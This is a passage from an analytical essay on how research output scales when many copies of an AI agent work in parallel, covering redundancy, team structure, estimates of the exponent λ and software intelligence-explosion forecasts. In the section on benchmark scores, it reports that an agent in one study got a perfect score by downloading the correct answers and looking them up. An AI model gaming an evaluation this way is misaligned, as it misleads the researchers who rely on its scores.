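Here s is the same for every copy and reflects how well the model suits the problem, while e_i is copy i's own luck. Choosing the best of N ideas selects for a high e_i but leaves s unchanged. If m_N is the expected best of N independent draws, the expected gain over a single copy is √(1−ρ) m_N. For 100 copies, m_N is about 2.5. At ρ = 0.5 the gain falls to about 1.8, the same as for 16 independent copies.

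The table shows how many independent copies a group is worth under each formula.

| Correlation ρ | 100 copies, averaged judgment | 100 copies, best idea | A million copies, averaged judgment | A million copies, best idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 70 | 10 | About 300,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 16 | 2 | About 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 3 | 1.1 | 10 |

Correlation therefore reduces the benefit of extra copies much more when they judge ideas than when they search for them. At ρ = 0.5, a search loses 29% of its gain regardless of the number of copies. If progress is proportional to that gain, the loss lowers δ in the research equation but does not change λ. At the same correlation, an averaged judgment barely improves beyond a few copies.

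The search formula is optimistic in two ways. It assumes that the company can recognise the best idea, which in research usually means running an experiment. It also assumes that every copy has some chance of producing any given idea, but if the model can't produce an idea at all, even a million copies won't find it.

### Copies that work alone

The simplest test is to give several copies the same problem and keep them apart. Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) did this in *AutoScientists*, as part of a larger study of a nine-agent research team in which every agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. One task was to improve the program that trains a small language model. Each experiment was a five-minute training run, scored by how well the resulting model predicted text.

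In one version of the test, six agents worked on their own copies of the program and could not see each other's results. Five of the six found the same first improvement within their first two experiments, which was to halve the amount of text the program processes before each weight update. About a third of the 50 experiments were duplicates.

This may be weaker evidence for the redundancy reading than it looks, because halving the batch was an excellent idea that six capable human researchers might well have found too. It produced more than half of the total improvement in the full team's main run. The isolated agents that got beyond this step followed separate paths and ended up with incompatible programs. The best of them lowered the score from 0.998 to 0.9833, while the full team reached 0.9777 (lower is better). Gao and colleagues tested the isolated agents only once, but three runs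 of the full team all finished between 0.9777 and 0.9795.

Whole teams also come up with similar ideas. When three separate teams set out to improve Kermut, a program that predicts how mutations affect a protein, all three gave it more sources of evidence and transformed the numbers it was learning to predict. Each team used a different transformation, and one added about twice as many sources as the others. A second or third team would have contributed variations on a strategy that the first had already found.

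Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) report a more troubling example in *Stateless Language Agents*. They gave three agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the same unfinished translation of an XML parser into assembly code, and let each agent decide what to add. In all three runs, all three agents chose the same feature. In the run they describe most fully, the shared choice was also a mistake, because none of the three versions raised the score.

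In that run, another agent using the same model had already proposed three different tasks, one for each worker, but the experimenters withheld its proposals. GPT-5.5 could evidently think of several next steps when one copy had to list them, but three copies choosing separately all picked the same task. Fixing this kind of redundancy takes little compute, since the planning agent uses less than 0.6% of the tokens in the normal version of the system, where workers receive their assignments. Withholding the assignments reduced average progress by 10% to 84% in four comparisons, with three runs of each version.

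Copies of a model sometimes all produce the same idea. *The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) tested language models on optimisation problems that a program could score. On one of them, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave exactly the same trivial answer in every run, so a hundred copies would have done no better than one. Identical answers are not necessarily bad, though. This one scored 0.71, far above the best answers from the two other models, which scored 0.13 and 0.14.

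### Copies that read each other's work

Copies often do the same work twice even when they share a notebook. Zhang and colleagues studied a run of CORAL, a system in which agents choose their own experiments and share notes and results. Four agents were working on an XML parser. Agent A raised the best score to 8.42, and agent B then adopted A's program as its new starting point. Both decided to make the parser reject certain duplicate attributes. A submitted its version and scored 8.74. Two minutes later, B submitted nearly identical code, including a helper function with the same name, and got the same score.

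Both agents noticed the overlap. B then posted a note saying what it would work on next so the others would avoid it. A had last checked the notes before B posted, and went on to build the same feature. They tied again, at 9.79. Within 13 minutes, the two agents had each built the same two features, and neither of B's versions improved the best score.

Agents could learn from the notes what the others had finished, but not reliably what they were about to do. Software can stop two agents from taking the same experiment better than notes can. In AutoScientists, agents take experiments from a queue that lets only one agent claim each entry, although two entries might still describe much the same idea.

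Reading other agents' work can also make later ideas more alike. Ann and colleagues compared single-model teams with mixed teams of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured the distance between the agents' solutions before and after they read one another's complete answers. The average distance fell from 0.315 to 0.229, mostly in a single round.

Copies of one model lost little from exchanging full solutions, presumably because their solutions were already similar. Compared with no interaction, debating answers raised same-model teams' scores by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 and lowered mixed teams' scores by 0.078. Two other ways of exchanging full solutions showed the same pattern. Mixed teams avoided the loss when every agent made its proposal independently and a model then looked at all of them, though that model usually just copied the best proposal.

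Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, measured similarity in a more general way. They turned each agent's full written reasoning into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the similarity of all pairs:

2/(n(n−1)) Σ_{i<j} ⟨z_i, z_j⟩

Here z_i is the list for agent i, scaled to length 1, and the angle brackets mean the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Similarity rose with the number of agents, and fell at each of three steps towards a more varied team. The rise is surprising because, if every agent answered independently, the expected similarity of a pair would be the same in a team of two as in a team of twenty. It may therefore come from how the agents interact rather than from their weights.

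Yang and colleagues call their measure coarse, and it is not the same as the ρ in the formulas. Two texts about the same problem will look similar even if one contains a much better idea. None of these experiments measured how closely the quality of copies' ideas is correlated across many research problems, which a forecaster would need to know.

### Different starting directions

Researchers can make copies differ by telling them to start in different places. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried this with nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The copies had to find a way to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and reached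 0.23.

Each copy had its own workspace, access to the others' code, and a forum where it could post findings. In one team, each copy also received its own starting direction, such as giving some training examples more weight than others, or using tools that examine a model's internal workings. This team reached a score of 0.97 in five days, after its nine copies had worked a combined 800 hours. The copies in another team received no directions. They soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). They still scored a little under 0.7, almost three times the humans' score.

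To track the variety of ideas, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort each proposal into one of eleven families of methods. They then calculated the entropy of the mix,

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

where p_k is the share of copies working on family k at that moment. Nine copies in nine different families give 3.2 bits, and nine copies in one family give zero. In the team without directions, entropy fell quickly as the copies crowded into a few families, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. The directions largely prevented this collapse.

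Anthropic describes the directions as intentionally ambiguous, so a very small difference in context is apparently enough to make identical copies explore different methods. However, the study compared only one team of each kind on one problem. Both teams also had a forum, so we can't tell from the study whether the undirected copies converged because they had the same weights or because they read about one another's early successes.

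It is also unclear how far the approach would scale. Nine copies fit into eleven families, but a thousand would put about 90 in each. Someone would then have to think of finer distinctions, and if another copy did this, its list might start to repeat.

In a later experiment by Anthropic, Claude had to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in smaller models, and it mostly settled on methods that were already popular in the research literature. For one of the ten, sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), 98% of the methods Claude proposed used the same published technique of training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Claude did find a new way to produce cleaner examples for this training.

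Claude's methods got good results despite their lack of variety. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed 20% on average. The comparison favours Claude, which could test and revise its methods while the humans could not. A group of copies can make good progress by refining one approach, but if a different approach to sycophancy had been best, only 2% of the proposals could have used it.

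### Copies that get stuck

Copies also repeat themselves over time. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran teams of four DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agents that could read one another's scored attempts. On a programming contest problem, the agents became more cautious as their histories grew. A typical change shrank from about 150 lines of code to 30, and the reasoning behind it from about 28,000 tokens to 7,000.

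Tan and colleagues then continued a stalled team's run in two ways. The agents raised their best score by only 1.4% over the next 30 attempts each when they kept their histories. When they kept only the best program, they raised it by 9.2%, at about 60% of the cost. These are averages of three runs, and the second figure varied a lot from run to run. But the pattern held across the study's four tasks, and 32 of 36 such resets led to a new best program in the following round.

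The weights were the same before and after each reset, so identical weights can't be the whole reason the teams stalled. Their own histories also contributed to the stall. In another task, a single agent said it had reached the practical limit at 1,710 processor cycles, but a team with resets reduced the same task to 1,077.

This seems to conflict with the AutoScientists result, where isolated agents wasted much of their budget because they had no shared record of what others had tried. Zhang and colleagues' system combines the benefits of isolation and a shared record. It keeps a full record but shows a summary of it only to the planning agent, while each worker sees only its own task, current program and latest result. When the workers could also read the whole record and one another's programs, the system finished a long run at 1,336 cycles on the same processor task, compared with an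 average of 1,112 in three normal runs.

The version with full access had only one long run, but shorter tests, with three runs each, gave results in the same direction. These results count against Patel's picture of a firm in which every insight reaches every copy immediately and in full. A search may go better if most copies know little about what the others are doing.

### A hundred Einsteins

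Trammell's remark that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr is a useful test of the two formulas. Suppose Einstein and Bohr were equally able and completely independent. If the task is to judge a theory by averaging opinions, the hundred Einsteins are worth less than the pair once ρ exceeds about 0.49. If the task is to come up with the single best idea, they are worth less only once ρ exceeds about 0.95. The remark is therefore quite plausible for judgment, but for new ideas it holds only if the Einsteins think almost exactly alike or Bohr has ideas that no Einstein would ever have.

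Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that such differences between thinkers matter a great deal. They rely on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page about problem solvers who each have their own methods for improving a solution. A solver gets stuck when none of its methods improves the solution any further. A solver with different methods might continue from there, but a hundred solvers with the same methods all get stuck in the same place. On sufficiently difficult problems, a varied group should therefore do better than a group of the best individuals.

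Singer and Garzino Demo also give the example of stomach ulcers. Doctors long disagreed about whether acid or bacteria caused them. In 1954, an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria, and most researchers abandoned the bacterial explanation. A few dissenters kept working on it and turned out to be right, but a field made up of copies might have had no dissenters.

Their case rests on theory and on human science, and they see no reason why it should not apply to AI. But copies of a language model do not have a fixed list of methods in the way that Hong and Page's solvers do. They choose their words partly at random, and a different context can send them in a different direction. AutoScientists provides a good example. Gao and colleagues gave a single agent and a full team the same well-tuned program to improve. The single agent found nothing in 100 experiments, while the team found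 seven improvements in 93. The single agent never even proposed the team's first improvement, a change to the order of two steps inside the model, although both used the same weights. The idea was unlikely for any one copy, but not out of reach. (The team's rules also required its agents to vary their proposals, which probably helped.)

There is less evidence that adding a different model would help. In Ann and colleagues' experiments, every same-model team scored zero on at least one problem, while the mixed team never did, which suggests that copies of one model tend to fail together. But the mixed team scored only about as well overall as the best same-model team. In a more controlled comparison on three problems, variety raised scores by 0.188. Without the problem on which GPT-4o kept giving the same very good answer, the advantage shrank to 0.014, statistically indistinguishable from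 zero. These models are also fairly old, and newer ones might be more or less different from each other.

Trammell himself expects further training to make copies less alike eventually, because neural networks are much easier to change than brains. The best evidence so far comes from Wen and colleagues, who varied only the prompts. The directions in those prompts changed which methods the copies explored, but a prompt may not remove a blind spot that comes from how the model reasons. None of these experiments gave copies of one model different training and then counted their ideas, or compared the variety of their ideas with that of a human team of the same size.

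## How output grows as agents are added

Trammell proposes an experiment in which larger and larger teams work on the same problem for the same time. This would show how much faster a team makes progress as it grows, which counting different ideas doesn't show. His example problem is making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train.

Progress on any problem slows as the easy improvements run out, and a large team uses them up sooner. Its later results can therefore look disappointing even if its members never duplicate work, so the experiment has to separate this effect from duplication. Trammell would also look for the team size at which additional agents mostly repeat one another or add coordination costs, and then test whether better tools raise that size.

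The research equation suggests a way to separate the effects. If N agents work for a time T, it gives

A(T)^β − A(0)^β = βδN^λ T

N and T appear only in the product N^λ T. If one agent needs a time T_1 to reach some result and N agents need T_N, then

λ = ln(T_1/T_N) / ln N

whatever the value of β. Ten agents that finish in a fifth of the time have a λ of 0.7. Comparing results after a fixed period is less informative, because λ then depends on what one assumes about β.

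A standard version of Trammell's example problem already exists. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, used a constrained version of a popular NanoGPT training competition as one of five tasks for assessing Claude Opus 5.5. Several of the following studies run parts of the experiment, but none runs all of it.

### Ten agents with a forum

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, came closest. They chose 12 problems that a program can score, such as speeding up code for AI chips, locating a source of groundwater pollution from well measurements, and completing missing proofs in a formal mathematics project. Agents worked for 12 hours on each task except one, which ran for six. Most experiments used Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights.

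Each agent had its own workspace. Agents in a team could also post and read notes on a shared forum, but they had no manager, roles or assigned work. They were asked in the prompt to report clear successes and failures with the exact change and score, but posting was optional.

One task was to classify the nodes of a network. A single agent scored 52.1 out of 100 on average. The best of ten agents working alone scored 69.1, and an average team of ten scored 79.0. Taking the best of ten separate attempts therefore accounts for 17 points of the improvement, and sharing accounts for the other 10 or so. The team beat the best of ten lone agents on 8 of the 12 tasks.

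On two of the other four, team results varied so much from run to run that an average team scored below the best lone agent. On a third, ten lone agents came within a few per cent of the best score by any method. On the fourth, almost every attempt failed, so the agents had little to share.

The forum posts mostly reported what an agent had tried and how it scored. From the first hour, agents marked posts with short tags such as WIN and FAIL. Some useful habits spread without instructions. On the groundwater task, after one agent announced an experiment before running it, 88% of its teammates began to do the same. When one agent found a new best solution, six of eight teammates submitted the same one in under ten minutes. Agents agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed, which helps a good solution spread but also draws the team towards one approach.

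### From ten agents to a hundred

Wang and colleagues also ran single teams of up to 100 agents on four of the tasks. Scores rose at first but fell on all four tasks between 64 and 100 agents. On two tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents that never communicated.

Splitting the same 100 agents into ten separate teams and keeping the best team's result beat the single large team by 8% to 30%. It also beat the best of 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. The largest gain came on the formal proofs, where the best lone agent completed 19.0% and the best team completed 54.8%.

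A simple model explains why. Suppose the scores of teams of size k follow a normal distribution with mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k. With B agents in total, the expected best score is

μ_k + σ_k m_(B/k)

where m_(B/k) is again the expected best of B/k draws from a standard normal distribution. On the network task, 100 lone agents should reach 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7, and ten teams of ten should reach 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1. The measured values were 81.5 and 95.1. Lone agents get many draws from a poor distribution, while a single team of 100 gets only one draw from a better one. The model correctly predicts whether ten teams or 100 lone agents do better on 9 of the 12 tasks.

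The decline beyond 64 agents is less certain than the advantage of small teams, because Wang and colleagues ran each large team size only one to five times per task. The forum's design may also have limited the large teams. With 64 or 100 agents, the forum held thousands of posts, and its index showed each agent only the newest 100 and any others that agent had not read, whereas smaller teams saw the whole index. In Trammell's terms, the experiment found the limit of one rather basic parallelization technology. Using ten separate forums raised that limit, and on the network task two teams of 50 both reached the maximum score of 100.

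### Managers, roles and training for teamwork

Wang and colleagues also replaced the forum with a manager, an agent that assigned work to the others and collected their reports. On three tasks, managed teams did worse than both forum teams and lone agents, whatever the number of agents. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the average forum team's 76.5. Workers had to wait for the manager and could learn about one another's findings only through it. Patel's central model would have the same reading problem on a much larger scale, with a million copies.

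A leader does less harm when it doesn't control all communication. *AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which every agent investigates the whole task, while a leader gives advice and passes on findings. The leader may send an unsolved problem to only one agent besides the one that found it, so that the whole team doesn't pursue the same uncertain diagnosis. It may send well-supported findings to any agent that could use them.

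Zhou and colleagues compared three ways of organising four agents to write fast programs for AI chips. The agents worked independently, shared findings, or shared findings and also had specialised roles, each with its own research direction, background knowledge and procedures. The study's two OpenAI models, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Luna, each attempted four programs, and seven of the eight combinations of model and program gave valid results.

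Sharing alone made the final program faster in five of the seven cases, but slower by 13% and 31% in the other two, both with the weaker model. Sharing with roles gave the fastest program in all seven, with running times 1.9% to 27.5% shorter than with independent agents and 1.3% to 33.9% shorter than with sharing alone. This fits the results of Wen and colleagues, whose copies also did better with different starting directions, but Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the runs, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. The comparison also can't show how output changes with team size, because every team had four members.

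Training can also make agents better at working together. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a 120-billion-weight model to act as a whole organisation. One copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists, which have the same weights but different instructions. The copies have a message board, shared files and an archive. Training credited every action by every copy according to the organisation's joint result, without estimating each copy's contribution. A time limit gave the copies an incentive to work in parallel.

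Organisations of this model outscored a single copy on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and the average gain across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points. On a test of advanced mathematical proofs, the score rose from 23.8% to 39.0%. Organisations did best on knowledge work that they could divide, and gained nothing on programming. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models that lacked this training into the same organisation, each model's scores fell on 12 of the 16 benchmarks.

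The organisations also changed during training. In software projects, the share of new hires who were team leaders rose from about 1% to 11%, and the share of runs in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. The share of opening plans that divided the work by component fell from 71% to 36%, and about half of the later plans instead set up a sequence of building, testing and reviewing. These copies evidently learned to use a hierarchy, though they could always write to each other directly, unlike the workers under the manager in Wang and colleagues' study.

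Much of the advantage came from doing more work. A single copy achieved about four fifths of the same gain when it produced as many tokens as an organisation, and eight independent copies with a way to choose the best answer scored about as well. The main benefit of organising was speed. Zarov and colleagues calculated that organisations reached similar scores about three times as fast as the single copy and nearly twice as fast as the independent ones.

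### Trading agents against time

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) varied both the number of agents and how long they ran. The agents, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, entered 30 past machine learning competitions. Each agent had its own chip and added its programs to a shared collection. Whenever an agent was free, the system picked one or two of these programs, favouring the best, for it to improve or combine.

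The score is the percentage of human competitors' entries that the system would have beaten, averaged over the competitions.

| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4, sharing programs | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8, sharing programs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, starting afresh each time | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Without a shared collection, eight agents ended up barely ahead of one. With it, they gained another 11 points. Hambardzumyan and colleagues summarised the results for sharing agents with a formula for the score P after t hours with N agents:

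P = 100g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log₁₀(2.631t + 1) × log₁₀(4.854N + 1)

For eight agents and 24 hours, the two logarithms are 1.81 and 1.60, so g is 2.81 and P is 73.8. The measured score was 71.8. For one agent, the formula gives 57.4, compared with a measured 56.8.

The formula fits the data well overall, but it predicts that going from four to eight agents adds 4.1 points after 24 hours, while the measured gain was 0.6. After 72 hours, four agents were slightly ahead of eight. The standard errors are about 3.5 points, so neither difference means much. But the data do not show that the last four agents helped, so it would be risky to extrapolate the formula to a thousand agents.

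The number that multiplies N seems to depend more on how the team works than on the model. Hambardzumyan and colleagues kept it at 4.854 for the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro and refitted the other two numbers using only the results from one and two agents. The formula then predicted the scores of eight agents to within about 3.6 points. If this held more widely, researchers could measure a coordination system once and reuse the result for better models.

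Under the formula, enough agents could reach any score below 100 in any amount of time, but the number needed can be impractically large. Matching in ten minutes what eight agents achieve in 24 hours would take about 4 × 10^17 agents, or about 166,000 if λ were constant at 0.5. Nobody has tested either figure, but the gap between them shows how much a forecast can depend on the shape of the curve beyond the measured range.

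### Stronger models and easier tests

Teamwork often helps less when the individual agents are better. Wang and colleagues repeated eight tasks with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Teams still clearly outperformed lone agents on two tasks. On a third, their lead shrank from 11% with ten agents to 2% with 100. The two methods tied on three tasks, and lone agents led slightly on the formal proofs. On the last task, lone agents led until both methods reached the maximum score. Wang and colleagues also cite Kim and colleagues, who found that the effect of coordination ranged from large gains to large losses, depending on the task.

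Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) reports a similar result for newer models. Vals AI ran GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on a programming benchmark, each at two levels of reasoning effort, as single agents and as teams. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, but their scores differed significantly from a single agent's in only one of the four comparisons. Letting one agent reason longer was often a reasonable alternative.

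Very capable copies might still gain from working together. A team can add little when a strong model nearly solves a test alone, but harder problems would leave more room for improvement. With DeepSeek, too, teams helped most on tasks that were still hard for the model.

Many copies of a weaker model can sometimes replace a stronger one. Ten Qwen agents cost about as much as one or two agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. On the formal proofs, one GPT-5.6-sol agent beat a team of ten Qwen agents. But for the price of five GPT-5.6-sol agents, eight Qwen teams reached 52.0%, while the best GPT-5.6-sol run reached 47.9%. Qwen teams won four of the eight comparisons at this price, partly because repeated runs of GPT-5.6-sol gave similar results and so added little.

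### Estimating λ

Dividing a team's score by a single agent's is a poor way to calculate λ, because scores cannot exceed 100. In the machine learning competitions, eight agents scored 71.8 and one scored 56.8, a ratio of 1.26, which gives a λ of only 0.11. The ratio could never exceed 1.76, so even a million agents that beat every human entry would have a λ of 0.04. Equal gains in score also may not represent equal progress, since moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile may take much more research than moving from the 50th to the 55th.

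Time comparisons avoid this problem because they use the score only to check that two teams have reached the same point. According to Hambardzumyan and colleagues' formula, eight agents reach one agent's 24-hour score in about 2.4 hours, which is 9.9 times as fast and gives a λ of 1.1. Without sharing, eight agents did slightly better in 24 hours than one did in 72, so λ was at least 0.5. Zarov and colleagues' organisations were about three times as fast as a single copy, which gives a λ of 0.5 if all nine possible members were working and a higher λ if fewer were.

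Two of Wang and colleagues' tasks also have scores that one can interpret as progress. One counts completed proofs. Agents working alone completed 3.5% of them on average, and teams of ten completed 23.2%, or 6.6 times as many. The other measures how many times faster an image-recognition program runs than the original, which starts at 1. The research equation then gives

N^λ = (A_N^β − 1) / (A_1^β − 1)

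where A_1 is the speed-up that one agent achieves and A_N the speed-up with N agents. One agent achieved 3.6 on average and a team of ten 6.7. If β is 0.8, as in the earlier examples, λ is 0.3. If β is 2, λ is nearly 0.6. A program that is close to the limits of its chip is very hard to improve further, so the higher value may be more realistic. This is the ambiguity that Trammell's experiment has to remove.

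| Comparison | Result | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 sharing agents instead of 1, formal proofs (Wang and colleagues) | 6.6 times as many proofs | 0.8 |
| 10 teams of 10 instead of 1 team, formal proofs (Wang and colleagues) | 2.4 times as many proofs | 0.4 |
| 10 sharing agents instead of 1, image program (Wang and colleagues) | Speed-up of 6.7 instead of 3.6 | 0.3 if β = 0.8 |
| 10 teams of 10 instead of 1 team, image program (Wang and colleagues) | Speed-up of 8.3 instead of 6.7 | 0.1 if β = 0.8 |
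| 8 sharing agents instead of 1, competitions (Hambardzumyan and colleagues) | Same score in 2.4 hours instead of 24 | 1.1 |
| 8 agents without sharing instead of 1, competitions (Hambardzumyan and colleagues) | Similar score in 24 hours instead of 72 | At least 0.5 |
| Organisation of up to 9 instead of 1, various benchmarks (Zarov and colleagues) | Similar scores in a third of the time | 0.5 or more |

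The value of 1.1 more likely reflects a single agent's poor use of extra time than a real advantage of eight copies over one researcher working eight times as fast. On Wang and colleagues' network task, a lone agent improved only from 52.0 to 52.7 between its sixth and twelfth hours. A team of two scored 57.4 after six hours, but the better of two agents that never communicated scored 57.6. The second agent helped by making a fresh start, which a single agent could also do by abandoning its work and starting over. A sped-up human researcher would presumably know when to start over.

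The estimates of λ for small teams therefore range from about 0.3 to 1. On the two tasks where the table allows a comparison, λ is 0.1 to 0.4 for going from ten agents to 100, well below its value for going from one to ten. The single large teams did even worse, since their scores fell as they grew from 64 agents to 100. A constant λ fits this pattern poorly. A forecaster who measured λ on teams of ten and applied it to a million copies would probably overestimate how much the copies could do with present methods of coordination.

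These numbers also include the effect of extra capacity for experiments. Hambardzumyan and colleagues gave every agent its own chip, and Wang and colleagues gave each one its own means of testing solutions, which for some tasks included a dedicated chip. Twice as many agents could therefore run twice as many experiments. In a software intelligence explosion, a growing number of copies has to share a fixed stock of chips. A λ for researchers alone would probably be lower.

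### From benchmark scores to research progress

In all these tests, a program could score each attempt. This matters more as the number of agents grows, because a team that keeps only its highest-scoring result also selects for mistakes in the scoring. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues let agents measure their own success, the average score stayed at about 56 or 57 between 24 and 72 hours. With fixed, hidden tests, it rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period.

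They also ran their system on 20 tasks from recent AI research, and it beat the best published result on 11. When they read the programs, they found problems with five of these successes. In one case, the agent got a perfect score by downloading the correct answers and looking them up. A larger search will find more of these shortcuts as well as more good ideas.

Such tests leave out many parts of real research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes gains in coding, scientific reasoning and long professional tasks. But Anthropic judges the model far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers, and its internal measures do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. A team of agents might likewise greatly improve a benchmark score while speeding up a company's research only slightly.

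The length of a task also affects the apparent value of extra agents. In *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, Dong and Shigida (2026) gave models 216 programming-contest problems. For the same money, many separate attempts solved more problems than one long run in which an agent could test and correct its program. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1−p)^k. One successful attempt solves the whole problem, so the copies don't need to communicate.

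Adding agents helps less on longer projects if each agent has to complete every step alone. Suppose an agent can attempt a step once a day and succeeds one time in ten. For a single step, one agent needs ten days on average and ten independent agents need about 1.5, so λ is 0.8. If the project has 20 steps, one agent needs 200 days on average and the fastest of ten still needs about 140. λ drops to 0.15, although neither the agents nor the difficulty of each step has changed.

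Sharing every success at the end of each day restores the advantage, and ten agents finish the 20 steps in about 31 days. A hundred agents finish in 20 days, and no larger team can do better, because each step takes at least one day. A test on short problems would therefore exaggerate what independent copies can do on long ones, and a test with only ten agents would not reveal the 20-day minimum.

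Short tests can also make teams look worse than they are. On a set of long tasks, Zarov and colleagues' organisations fell behind a single copy while they hired and planned. Organisations with two or four specialists overtook it after about 0.4 hours and stayed ahead for the rest of the 12-hour test. Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared eight agents with one that had used the same total chip time. The eight led by 3.1 points after 24 chip-hours and by 7.5 after 144. A good coordination system may need time before its benefits outweigh the extra work it creates, and none of these tests lasted longer than a few days.

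### Ten thousand agents on one proof

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a much larger group, of about 10,000 agents working at the same time, has since answered a question about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. The agents proved that a fluid that starts at rest, with a smooth force acting on it, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. They finished about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents, and writing the proof in a form that a computer could check took another 17 hours.

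While working on this problem, agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they spent most of their effort on their own work. If every agent had read every message, and each message had only 100 tokens, together they would have read 2.7 trillion tokens, about 20 times as many as they wrote.

People also did some of the coordination. OpenAI's staff chose the problems and assigned different versions of the question to separate groups. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem, for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the solution to the related problem. They encouraged the groups to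 try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* likewise describes the agents as autonomous but working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

OpenAI's setup resembled the methods that did well in the smaller experiments. Agents shared freely within a group, the groups started in different directions, and only selected findings passed between them. A group a hundred times larger than any in Wang and colleagues' study produced one connected proof, which is encouraging for the one-mind view. But mathematicians don't have to wait for training runs, so the result is weak evidence about work whose steps take weeks of computing.

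It also gives no value for λ, because OpenAI did not report how a smaller group did on the same problem with the same help, and it switched the agents to a further-trained model during the work. The 100 agents that solved the related problem had an easier task, and their answer became part of the larger group's starting point. To find out how much the other 9,900 agents contributed, OpenAI would have to give the same problem and 88 hours to 100 agents that had never seen the solution.

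## What one giant researcher would change in the forecasts

The experiments give a wide range of values for λ, and none for groups as large as those in takeoff models. A forecaster can still see how much λ matters by running the models with different values. The results depend on what kind of advantage copies have over people and on what research needs besides researchers.

### One-time gains and changed exponents

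At λ = 0.5, doubling a group makes progress 1.41 times as fast, so the average contribution per researcher falls by 29%. Copies could achieve more than people at every group size without having a higher λ, if their average contribution still fell by 29% per doubling. A higher λ would require the average to fall by less with each doubling.

Suppose better coordination doubles effective effort whatever the size of the group. Replacing R with 2R in the research equation multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, which is 1.41 at λ = 0.5. This is equivalent to increasing δ and doesn't change r. In the earlier example with λ = 1 and β = 0.8, where efficiency became infinite after five years, doubling effective effort would cut the time to two and a half years. With λ = 0.5 and the same β, growth would start at 141% a year instead of 100%, but it would still slow down. After five years, efficiency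 would be 44 times its starting level instead of 21.

Several of the advantages of copies look like one-time gains. A company saves the same amount of training on the tenth copy as on the ten-thousandth. Avoiding duplicated work is more likely to raise λ, because duplication usually gets worse as a group grows. An experimenter would have to compare groups of copies of different sizes to tell the two kinds of gain apart, because either kind could explain why ten copies achieve more than ten people.

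One-time gains can still matter a great deal to a forecast, since most forecasts cover only a few years. The initial jump accounts for most of the compression that Davidson and Houlden expect. With 30 times as many researchers, each 30 times as fast, their model gives a speed-up of about 15 times at λ = 0.6 and 30 times at λ = 1. On the redundancy reading, where the extra copies add nothing, faster thinking alone would still give a large speed-up of 5.5 times.

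### What a different λ does to r

To forecast what happens after the jump, one needs an r for copies. Historical growth rates fix only the ratio λ/β, so a forecaster has to bring in values of λ from elsewhere. If copies and people face the same β, the correction is

r for copies = r for people × (λ for copies / λ for people)

The table applies it to three values of r listed in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*: one for computer chess, Davidson and Houlden's median, and an Epoch AI estimate for language models. The table assumes that λ for people is 0.5.

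| Estimate | Copies at λ = 0.3 | Copies at λ = 0.5, like people | Copies at λ = 1 | λ at which r is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.66 | 0.60 |
| Davidson and Houlden's median | 0.72 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.42 |
| Language models | 1.13 | 1.89 | 3.78 | 0.26 |

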